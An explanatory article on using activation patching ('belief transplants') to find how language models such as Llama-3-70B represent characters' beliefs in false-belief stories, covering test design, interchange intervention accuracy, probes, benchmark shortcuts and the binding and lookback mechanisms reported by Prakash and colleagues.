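# Transplanting characters' beliefs between stories to find where language models track who believes what

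## What a belief transplant is and what it can show

A belief transplant is an experiment on the internal activity of a language model. A researcher runs the model on two short stories that differ in what a character believes, or in whether the character saw some event. The researcher then copies part of the model's activity from the run on one story, called the donor story, into the run on the other, called the original story, and checks whether the model's answer about the character in the original story changes as a hypothesis predicts. The general technique is usually called interchange intervention or activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also list causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. Researchers apply it to stories about who believes what to find out whether a model keeps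 a character's belief separate from the facts of the story or reaches the right answer in some other way.

### The false-belief task

The stories come from developmental psychology. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner showed children sketches in which a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and the object is moved while the character is away. They asked where the character would look on returning. The right answer is the original place, because the character now has a false belief, one that differs from what is true in the story. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both sketches, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds, according to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*.

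Two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the test for autistic children. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, and Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where she will look for it. A child who answers "the basket" has kept Sally's belief separate from their own. Bloom and German (2000) describe this version as the one that became standard, and point out that passing it takes more than an understanding of belief. The child also has to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both hiding places, so a wrong answer can have several causes.

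With language models, the right answers are harder to interpret than the wrong ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey, reports that the leading models match humans on many tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or know, but that their performance is brittle under simple changes to the test. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) covers 41 models with public weights and found that larger ones respond more to what a character could have known. These results don't show how a model arrives at "the basket". It might track Sally's belief or repeat a place name that happens to be in the right part of the text.

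In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked a model with 3 billion parameters what one character thinks another believes about the colour of a cup. The model was right 94% of the time when the text named only one colour, but only 28% of the time when it named two, well below the 50% expected from guessing between them. The model lacked the ability that the 94% suggested, since copying the only colour named was enough to answer correctly. Experimenters can design tests that rule out this shortcut, and also the habit of repeating whichever colour came last, but only if they think of them first. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) argues that existing tests compare models' behaviour with human behaviour and ignore the underlying computation. It also doubts that there will ever be a test for every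 behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. The alternative is to examine the computation inside the model.

### What there is to copy

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. The text then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer reads these vectors and adds something to them, and the running total at a token is that token's residual stream. If r(ℓ) is the vector at some token when it enters layer ℓ, then

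r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ).

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of many heads working in parallel, and each head computes queries, keys and values by multiplying the residual stream by learned matrices. The token receiving information has a query, q. Each token that might supply information has a key, k, which is compared with the query to set that token's weight, and a value, v, which carries the information to be copied. The weight is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in the key, so a token whose key aligns well with the query gets most of the weight. The head adds up the values in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the receiving token's residual stream.

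At the end of the question "Where will Sally look?", an attention head may form a query that matches a key at the word "basket" some lines earlier, and so bring information about the basket to the last token. The model computes its next word from that token's vector after the final layer.

Because layers add to the stream, information that an early layer writes at "Sally" can still be available many layers later. The models in these experiments also process text strictly from left to right, so when the question comes after the story, the vector at "basket" is the same whichever question follows. The model must therefore either store what it will need about the marble in the story's vectors before it reaches the question, or work it out at the end.

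### The transplant, step by step

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case. Both stories take place in a restaurant and end with the question of what Bob believes the bottle contains. In the donor story, Bob fills the bottle with beer, and the model answers "beer". In the original story, a man named David fills it, and Bob does not appear. The instructions at the top tell the model to answer "unknown" for a character who has no belief about the container, and here it does.

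1. Run the model on the donor story and store the residual-stream vector at a chosen token and layer. Here the token is the name "Bob" in the story.
2. Run the model on the original story as far as the same layer.
3. Overwrite the vector at the matching place, the name "David", with the stored one.
4. Let the remaining layers run, changing nothing else by hand.
5. Read the answer.

After the swap, the model's answer is "beer". *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to such methods for non-experts, counts three passes through the model: the donor run, the original run without the edit, and the original run with it. Researchers repeat the edited pass for every layer, and often for many tokens, to map where the information sits at each depth.

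Swaps at the two ends of that picture reveal little. Overwriting the name at the bottom of the stack, before any layer has acted, amounts to typing "Bob" in place of "David". Overwriting the last token's vector at the top copies in the donor's finished answer. Researchers can learn more in between, from the layer at which a swap at the name stops working and the layer at which a swap at some other token starts to work. Even there, a successful swap shows only that the information has arrived at that point. It doesn't show which earlier component worked it out, because a vector at a given layer already contains the results of all the layers below it.

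A successful transplant also reveals only how the model handles what differs between the two stories. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping between them finds the parts of a model that deal with which politician it is, but misses the parts that register that the answer should be a country, since that is the same in both. A belief transplant can also mislead when the stories differ in more than the belief. If Sally's belief and the marble's real position both differ between donor and original, a swap that changes the answer may have transferred only the marble's real position.

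A swap that leaves the output unchanged may still have copied relevant information, although *PatchLens* takes this result to mean that the information was somewhere else. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit whose output needs two components at once. Copying either one alone from a run that works into a run that doesn't has no effect, even though both belong to the mechanism. Copying either one from the failing run into the working one breaks the output, which shows that both matter. Changing the answer from "unknown" to "beer" tests whether the copied vector is enough to produce the answer. To learn whether the model needs that vector, a researcher has to make the opposite swap and see whether "beer" disappears. Neither result implies the other, and some models have backup heads that partly take over when an edit disables the usual ones.

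Steering is a different kind of edit, in which a researcher adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity to push its answers one way. It copies nothing from a donor run, so it can show that a direction influences answers, but it doesn't test whether the state from a particular story carries that story's content.

### Predicting the answer

A changed answer alone is weak evidence, because a crude enough edit will change almost any answer. Researchers therefore predict the new answer in advance. They write their hypothesis as a causal model, which is in effect a short program with a few variables and rules. A program for the Sally story could have one variable for where the marble is and another for where Sally last saw it. It would return the first when asked where the marble is and the second when asked where Sally believes it is.

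The researcher then makes the same swap in the program, setting "where Sally last saw it" to its value in the donor story and leaving everything else as in the original. The program predicts that the answer about Sally will change and the answer about the marble will not. An alternative program that uses a single variable for the marble's location to answer both questions predicts that both answers will change. The researcher guesses which vector in the language model corresponds to the variable, makes the swap there, and compares the model's answers with the program's. If they match under every corresponding swap, the program is a causal abstraction of the model, which means it is a simpler description that accurately captures the model's inner workings as far as those variables go.

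If a swap makes the model give the donor story's answer, the researcher may have moved only the answer word. Prakash and colleagues built a pair of stories to test whether a swap can instead move a marker for the answer's position. The original story names beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. The donor story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, and its right answer, tea, comes first. Suppose that at some middle layer the last token holds only a marker for "the first drink in the story" and not yet any drink. Copying that marker into the original story should then produce "beer", which is not the answer in either run. The model did answer "beer" when they copied the last token's vector at layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and it answered "tea" when they copied it from beyond layer 56. An edit that only disturbed the model or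 carried over a finished answer seems unlikely to produce that pattern.

The usual score for such experiments is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (pairs where the edited model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts) ÷ (all pairs).

Suppose a researcher has five pairs of stories about the colour of a cup, and the hypothesis predicts that the edited model will give the donor's colour each time. The model gives that colour in three pairs, keeps its original answer in one, and switches to a colour from neither story in the other. The IIA is 3/5, or 60%, although the edit changed the answer in four pairs. Prakash and colleagues use 80 pairs per experiment, so each pair accounts for 1.25 percentage points.

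Ordinary accuracy is a special case. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, notes that IIA reduces to it when donor and original are the same input, since the swap then changes nothing. High accuracy on normal inputs leaves plenty of room for the hypothesis to be wrong, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only when both are true. It has two internal units:

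h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b  
h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum exceeds 1 only when a = b = 1, where it is 1.05, so the network is right on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that h₁ stores a and h₂ stores b. One test uses a = 0, b = 1 as the original input and a = 1, b = 0 as the donor, and copies h₁ from the donor to the original. If the hypothesis is correct, a is now true and b is still true, so the output should be "true". But the network adds 0.45 from the donor to 0.5 from the original, gets 0.95, and outputs "false". Each of the two units can be swapped for 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the hypothesis's prediction in 6 of them, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

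That number overstates the support for the hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts "false" in 24 of the 32 swaps, and the network answers "false" in all 24, but so would a network that always answered "false". In the 8 swaps where the hypothesis predicts "true", the network matches it only twice. An IIA therefore needs to be compared with the score of an edit that does nothing or makes an arbitrary change. In belief experiments where the predicted answer always differs from the original one, an edit with no effect scores zero, so the IIA is easier to take at face value.

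In theory, a hypothesis is an exact abstraction of the network if its IIA is 100% over all possible pairs, and an approximate one if its IIA is lower, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. In practice, researchers test only a sample of pairs and rarely reach 100%. They may also swap only a subspace, which is a small set of directions within the vector. Steele and colleagues warn that searching for the directions that work best can find ones that fit the hypothesis but that the model itself does not use.

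### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe is an older and less demanding way to look inside a model. It is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact from the model's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained probes on the activity of attention heads. The models seemed to represent the character's belief separately from what an all-knowing reader would believe.

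A good probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives two reasons for doubt: the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the fact in question, and later layers may never use what the probe found. A probe with enough capacity can even score well by exploiting noise.

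*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a language model picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of these trials, so the information was still present at that layer even though the model answered wrongly.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and transplants on an image model that counts objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches of the image that contain an object with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those patches from another image no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but copying one from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. A researcher using only the probe to find where these patches affect the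 answer would have picked the wrong layers. The study tested one small model on an artificial task with 20 pairs of images, so it shows that the two measures can disagree, but not how often they do.

Evidence from a language model is more mixed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by breaking the model's activity down into many small features. Of the 100 features that weighed most in the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the answer flipped 13% of answers, removing 16 that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the first two figures moved closer together,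 to about 12% and 8.5%. So the features that mattered only to the probe still had more influence than random ones, and the probe was a poor but not useless guide to the model's workings.

Transplanting a vector can show whether it influences the model's answer, which a probe leaves open. But as Huang and Chang also point out, a transplant can show that influence without showing what information the vector carries. Patches to the middle layers of their image model pushed the count towards the donor image's, but often failed to transfer the correct total when the donor image had three or four objects. To show that a vector carries a character's belief, the researcher has to build the two stories so that a transplanted belief and a transplanted fact about the world would lead to different answers.

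## Choosing stories and models that make the result readable

Researchers have run belief transplants on three main sets of stories, which differ in whether a character can hold a false belief. Characters in CausalToM, which Prakash and colleagues wrote for their experiments, can't hold false beliefs. BigToM has richer stories, in which a character may miss a change and go on believing something false. In the colour stories of Steele and colleagues, a character believes an object is one colour when it is really another.

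### CausalToM

A CausalToM story has two characters, two objects and two states. In the standard example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what one of them believes one of the containers holds. Under the rules at the top of the prompt, a character forms a belief only by acting or by watching someone else act, and otherwise the answer is "unknown". One story template has only these elements, and three more add statements about who can see whom. If the story states that "Bob can observe Carla's actions", for example, Bob also knows about the coffee.

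Prakash and colleagues built the set so that they could change one element of a story at a time. They can replace any of 103 names, 21 objects and 23 states, reverse the order of the two actions, or switch visibility on or off, and the story still makes sense. To test whether the model links Bob, the bottle and the beer by their position in the story, a researcher can write a pair of stories that differ only in those positions. The answer "unknown" also helps, because a change from "unknown" to "beer" is easy to spot. But without visibility statements, "unknown" is the right answer to two of the four possible questions about each story (Bob on the cup and Carla on the bottle), so a model that tends to answer "unknown" would get those right without tracking anyone's beliefs.

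The main weakness of CausalToM is that each character fills a different container. Bob knows what is in the bottle because he filled it. He either knows what is in the cup, because he saw Carla fill it, or has no belief about it. Nobody changes the contents afterwards, so no belief in these stories is false. A model could answer every question from a single record of what each container holds, plus a rule for whether the character has access to that information. The predicted answer is the same whether a researcher copies "beer" as Bob's belief or as the bottle's real content. Prakash and colleagues say their findings cover both partial knowledge and false beliefs, but only a smaller set of tests, on BigToM, involved false beliefs.

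### BigToM

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, had GPT-4 write 200 scenarios from a fixed causal template and assembled 25 versions of each, for 5,000 test items. In one scenario, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor believes the pitcher contains almond milk in the true-belief version, where she sees the swap, and oat milk in the false-belief version, where she doesn't.

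The two versions differ only in the sentence about what Noor saw, so they are well suited to a transplant. If a researcher copies the activity at that sentence from the run in which Noor sees the swap into the run in which she doesn't, the answer should change from oat milk to almond milk. The pitcher contains almond milk in both stories, so an edit that carried over only its actual contents would change nothing. However, an edit that broke the model's tracking of Noor, so that it answered with the pitcher's actual contents instead, would also produce "almond milk". The reverse transplant is harder to explain this way, because its predicted answer, oat milk, is false in both stories.

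Other changes to BigToM stories are hard to make. Prakash and colleagues give the example of a story in which a gate opens and releases floodwater. If a researcher changes only the gate, keeping it closed, the story still describes the flood and no longer makes sense. The researcher then has to rewrite later sentences too, so the donor and original differ in several ways, and a successful transplant could have carried over any of them. Gandhi and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the items contain commonsense errors.

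Some BigToM questions don't have a clear enough answer for a transplant, because a researcher who is unsure of the right answer to the original story can't predict the right answer to the edited one. One type asks what a character believes given what they did next, without saying whether they noticed the change. Human participants got only 82% of these right in the true-belief version and 72% in the false-belief version, which Gandhi and colleagues attributed to real uncertainty about what the character had learned.

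BigToM also has an optional sentence that states the character's first belief ("Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk"). With this sentence in the story, many models kept answering with the stated belief even when the character saw the change. GPT-4's accuracy on true-belief stories fell from 99% to 91%. The sentence also gives the answer to the false-belief question, so studies of how a model infers a belief from what a character saw should leave it out.

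### The colour stories

Steele and colleagues use two-sentence stories: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes one of three openings. The correct answer is blue for "Anna thinks the cup is" and red for "In fact the cup is". The third opening, "The cup is", has no right answer and shows which colour the model gives by default, usually the real one.

Because both colours describe the same cup, these stories allow the most direct test of whether a model stores beliefs apart from facts. If a transplant changes Anna's belief from blue to green, the model should still complete the second opening with "red".

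The drawback is that the model doesn't have to infer anything, since the text states Anna's belief. To test inference, Steele and colleagues wrote a separate set of stories, which they call selective visibility. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, Carol sees Anna but not Ben, and the model completes "Carol thinks the cup is". Both kinds of story use a few short names, four colours and a handful of sentence patterns, so they treat their results as controlled tests of a mechanism and not as a measure of how well models understand beliefs in ordinary prose.

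### Shortcuts that look like belief tracking

Ever since the first claims that models could pass such tests, people have worried that they pass without tracking beliefs. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed small details in stories about which GPT-3.5 had answered questions correctly. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still assigned a 95% probability to Sam believing the bag was full of chocolate. In another, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When asked where Mark himself thinks the cat is, the model assigned a 99% probability to the basket.

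Those failures are now partly resolved. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering cope better with altered stories. Some of the original errors may also have had little to do with belief. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which many of them disappeared once the prompt stated what the change implied. Gandhi and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 improved when they added a line saying that the character could see through the transparent object.

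Shortcuts remain common in the tests. According to *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), two simple rules answer 87% of the questions in the ExploreToM benchmark. When a question asks which room something is in, the answer is nearly always the only or most prominent room in the story. When it asks about a container, naming the last one mentioned is right 72% of the time, whatever the character believes. These shortcuts inflate benchmark scores, and in a transplant experiment they could lead a researcher to successfully move a vector that holds "the last container mentioned" and report that it holds a belief.

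The simplest shortcut is copying, which let Steele and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model pass the one-colour stories. It did worse than guessing on the two-colour stories, which had the form "Ben thinks the cup is blue. Anna knows the cup is actually red", followed by a prompt for what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The model tended to answer with the real colour, and this tendency could not be detected in stories that mentioned only one colour.

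Using two colours doesn't rule out recency, where a model simply repeats whichever colour came last. In the selective-visibility stories, a model that does this is always right when the painter Carol saw goes last and always wrong when that painter goes first. Steele and colleagues therefore randomise the order of the two actions and report both the average accuracy and the order gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the two orders. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 87%, but its order gap was 28 percentage points, so it must have been nearly perfect in one order and right only a little over 70% of the time in the other. Pythia-2.8B relied on recency even more, and its accuracy halved when the painter Carol saw went first. Falcon3-3B was unreliable in both orders. Three models with about 7 billion parameters, each from a different family, solved the task in both orders, and GPT-4o and Gemini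 2.5 made no errors.

Steele and colleagues conclude that the ability appears between 3 and 7 billion parameters. They tested both sizes in only one family, Qwen, and part of the difference there comes from the prompt. After four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B still scored 87% but no longer depended on the order. On the stories with a believed and a real colour, similar examples raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 95% but led the smaller one to a new strategy that again depended on the order. Worked examples can thus bring out an ability the model already has or lead it to another shortcut, and only the order gap distinguishes the two. Steele and colleagues write the examples with different verbs and sentence structures from the test stories to keep the model from copying a pattern from them.

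### Models that can already do the task

A transplant needs a model that answers the unedited stories correctly. Otherwise, the program meant to predict the model's answers after a transplant already mispredicts its answers to the unedited stories. A failed transplant is also hard to interpret, because the donor run may never have contained the belief the researcher tried to copy. The researcher also needs access to the model's weights to read and overwrite its internal activity, so Steele and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 only on their answers.

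Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models on CausalToM, in ten runs of 100 stories each, and continued with only the three that scored above 80% both with and without visibility statements. The table gives accuracies for these three and for four models that did not meet the threshold.

| Model | Without visibility statements | With visibility statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
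| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (not instruction-tuned) | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 52.7% | 38.8% |

Size alone is a poor guide, since Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did far better than a Gemma model with almost twice as many parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be accurate enough for experiments on what a character knows about their own container, but not for experiments with visibility statements, because it gets more than a quarter of those stories wrong. Instruction tuning (extra training in following requests) more than doubled Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on those stories, though part of that gain may come from following the rule about "unknown" rather than from tracking beliefs better.

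For the transplants, Prakash and colleagues kept only stories that the model had answered correctly. This excludes few stories with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it would exclude more than two thirds of those with visibility statements, and the model would have answered some of the rest correctly by luck. In either case, the IIA is evidence about how the model works when it succeeds, not about how it goes wrong on the excluded stories.

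A model needs to answer questions about both true and false beliefs correctly. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested Mistral-7B on BigToM questions about what a character believes, leaving out the sentence that states the character's first belief. It got 95% of the true-belief versions right, 33% of the false-belief versions, and both versions of the same scenario in 31% of cases. A model that always reports what is really in the pitcher would produce a similar pattern. Gandhi and colleagues count a correct false-belief answer only if the model also gets the true-belief version right, because a model that overlooked the swap would also answer "oat milk". GPT-4 scored 97% by that standard.

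The broadest survey of open models suggests that few would qualify on less tailored stories. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Sean Trott and colleagues gave 41 models from five families 192 passages in which one character moves an object while another is either present or away. They balanced which location the passage mentions first and which it mentions last, so that a model could not do well by favouring either position. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two locations rather than asking it for an answer. In 14 of the 41 models (34%), these probabilities shifted reliably with whether the other character had been present. Average accuracy was 56.4%, barely above chance. The best models, 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the OLMo scores, since *Traces of Social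 Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a search of OLMo 2's training data found none of these scenarios.

Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. Asking instruction-tuned models a direct question instead of having them complete a sentence added less than 3 points on average. Both people and models were more likely to name the object's first location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". If the donor and the original differed in this wording, they would therefore differ in more than the belief.

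In a supplementary test on larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 73.4% of the same passages right, compared with 95.2% on CausalToM without visibility statements. CausalToM has shorter stories and its prompt includes the rules for belief, which probably accounts for much of the gap. The transplants on CausalToM therefore test the model under unusually favorable conditions, and it may work differently, or less consistently, on stories like those of Trott and colleagues.

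The same model can qualify on one sample of stories and not on the next. Steele and colleagues set minimum accuracies for the believed and the real colour before running transplants, and drew five samples of stories to see how stable the result was. The Qwen models with 7 billion parameters met both minimums on only one of the five samples. The 14-billion-parameter version met them on all five, and the team made it their main Qwen model for comparing beliefs with facts.

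## Moving what a character believes about an object

Prakash and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used belief transplants to work out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about CausalToM stories. Their first experiments use stories without visibility statements, in which neither character sees what the other does. Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is usually what Carla believes the cup contains, to which the correct answer is "coffee".

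The researchers began with a coarse test, swapping "Bob" into the story about David, which changes the model's answer from "unknown" to "beer". They repeated this swap across tokens and layers, and ran similar tests for the object and the drink. In the object test, the question asks about a bottle, but the original story has a mug instead. In the drink test, the original story has milk instead of beer. A swap succeeds if the model then answers "beer".

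The successful swaps show that information about the character and the object, here Bob and the bottle, moves from their names in the story to the last token of the prompt. Near the final layers, the drink replaces that information, coming directly from the word "beer" in the story. The coarse test can't show what the earlier information is. It could be the names themselves or a more abstract marker of which part of the story to look in.

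### How models link words that belong together

A model has to keep track of which drink goes with which person even when a story has nothing to do with belief. Researchers call this the binding problem. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied it in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, using passages where, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To place Bob in Bangkok, the model has to link him with Thailand, not France. They proposed that the model attaches the same internal label, called a binding ID, to both members of a pair. Alice and France would share one label, Bob and Thailand would share another, and the model would answer a question about Bob by finding the country with his label.

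They also proposed that the model simply adds the label to the vector for the word:

vector at "France" = f(France) + b(1)  
vector at "Thailand" = f(Thailand) + b(2)

Here f depends only on the country and b only on the label. If this is right, the difference d = b(2) − b(1) is the same for every pair of countries, and a researcher can estimate it by averaging over many passages. Adding d to the vector at "France" and subtracting it from the vector at "Thailand" should exchange the labels without changing the countries, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

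This happened in LLaMA-30B, where exchanging the labels on the two countries reduced accuracy on the original pairing from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the labels on the two people reduced it to at most 1%. When Feng and Steinhardt exchanged both pairs of labels, accuracy returned to at least 97%, because Alice and France matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Models also use methods other than binding IDs. The same paper describes a question-answering task in which the model linked words in another way.

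Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the labels differ mainly by order of appearance. Their texts put seven things in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the vectors for the boxes line up along a single direction, from the first box to the last. The model normally completes "Box Z contains the" with "coffee". When the researchers moved the vector at "Z" one step along this direction, the model answered "stone", and after two steps it answered "map". They called the information encoded along this direction an ordering ID.

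The steps don't match the boxes exactly. In the same example, the third step gave "map" again, and the fourth skipped the coat and went to the string. Dai and colleagues explain that each ordering ID covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or jump over the next. This experiment also uses steering rather than a transplant.

An ordering ID differs from a word's position in the text. Adding "I will find out that" to the front of a passage moves every box later in the text, but the first box is still first. Dai and colleagues used passages like this to separate order from position, and concluded that the direction mostly encodes order. In another experiment, Feng and Steinhardt made the model treat two stored vectors as if they had swapped places in the text, and its answers barely changed. The two results are compatible if the model assigns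 labels by order when it first processes the words, and later matches those labels regardless of position.

Prakash and colleagues adopted ordering IDs for their account of belief, with separate IDs for characters, objects and states. In the restaurant stories, the states are drinks. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are the second of each.

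### The binding lookback and the answer lookback

They hypothesize that the model finds the answer through lookbacks. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of the same ID. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. An attention head can form its query from the pointer and its key from the address. Since both come from the same ID, the query and key align well, and the head brings the payload forward to the later token.

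Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favours this arrangement because the question comes after the story, so it helps the model to store each piece of information under an address and fetch it only if the question requires it.

For stories without visibility statements, the hypothesis has two lookbacks (a third, the visibility lookback, deals with statements about who can see whom). In simplified form, the program is:

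```
STORY
  Bob, bottle and beer each get ordering ID 1
  Carla, cup and coffee each get ordering ID 2
  at "beer":    address (character 1, object 1), payload: drink 1
  at "coffee":  address (character 2, object 2), payload: drink 2

BINDING LOOKBACK
  pointer = (ID of character in question, ID of object in question)
  find the token whose address equals the pointer
  bring its payload to the last token

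ANSWER LOOKBACK
  new pointer = the payload just fetched
  find the drink whose own ID equals the new pointer
  answer with that word
```

When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the pointer is (2, 2). This pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the binding lookback brings "drink 2" to the last token. The answer lookback then uses "drink 2" to find the word "coffee". The payload of the first lookback becomes the pointer of the second, which Prakash and colleagues compare to a double pointer in C.

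A simpler program could fetch the word "coffee" in the first step and still give the same answers as the two-step program to every ordinary question. Accuracy on unedited stories therefore can't show whether the model uses two steps, but a transplant between the steps can.

The published pseudocode describes how the model finds a belief but not how it detects that a character has none. If the question is what Carla believes the bottle contains, the pointer is (2, 1), which matches neither address. The right answer is "unknown", but the pseudocode has no rule that produces it.

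### An answer that neither story gives

The earlier swap at the last token, which gave "beer" at some layers and "tea" at others, tests for a second step. In Prakash and colleagues' donor story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with water. The question in both stories is what Carla believes the cup contains. The program predicts a different result for each stage where the swap could happen.

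| Last token's vector in the original run | What it carries | Where the answer comes from | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | "drink 2", later the word "coffee" | Second drink in the original story | coffee |
| Replaced after the answer lookback (payload) | The word "tea" | The donor run, which has already fetched the word | tea |
| Replaced before the answer lookback (pointer) | "drink 1" | First drink in the original story | beer |

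In nearly all of the 80 pairs, the answer was "beer" at layers 34 to 52 and "tea" beyond layer 56. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the answer lookback takes place between layers 52 and 56. Even a perfect score on 80 pairs would be compatible with a true success rate of around 96%, but the result is clear enough that this margin hardly matters.

The answer "tea" is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a swap near the top of the model copies over the donor run's finished answer. The model would then answer "tea" whether it follows the two-step program or fetches the word in a single step.

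The answer "beer" is harder to get by accident. The donor story doesn't mention beer, so the copied vector can't have contained the word. The later layers must have taken "beer" from the original story, using something in the vector that has a meaning in both stories, such as "the first drink". The swap therefore moved a reference to a belief's content rather than the content itself, and that reference points to a different drink in the original story.

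*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes two other kinds of reference that a model could use instead of order, but neither predicts "beer". A name-based pointer holds the item that the question asks about and finds whatever goes with it. Since the question is about Carla and the cup in both stories, copying this pointer would leave the answer at "coffee". A direct pointer leads to one particular word, which for the donor is "tea". That word doesn't occur in the original story, so the copied pointer would find nothing.

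However, the story has only two drinks, so "the first drink" is also "the drink that isn't the right answer". An edit that made the model avoid "coffee" could also produce "beer". It's hard to see why a vector from a story about tea and water would have that effect, but longer lists are a better test because the hypothesis then has to predict one item out of many.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran that test. In the original text of one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the donor text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann, who is second. If the last token holds an order-based pointer, the swap should produce "jam", the second item in the original list. A name-based pointer should produce "ale", which Ann loves in the original, and a direct pointer should produce "pie".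 Because the swap would also produce "pie" if the last token already held the donor's answer, they needed a further experiment to confirm that direct pointers exist.

In lists of 20 groups of three linked items, the order-based pointer determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers from the small Gemma model that Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined most closely. Many of the remaining answers were items near the right position, as if the pointer gave only an approximate position, and the name-based and direct pointers had more influence there. The researchers saw this mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A program that combined all three kinds of pointer predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

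These results support reading "beer" as "the first drink", since order does determine the answer near the ends of a list. They also limit how far that reading extends. A CausalToM story has two drinks, one at each end of the list, which is the easiest case for ordering IDs. In a story with twenty characters, the same swap would probably give a much less regular result.

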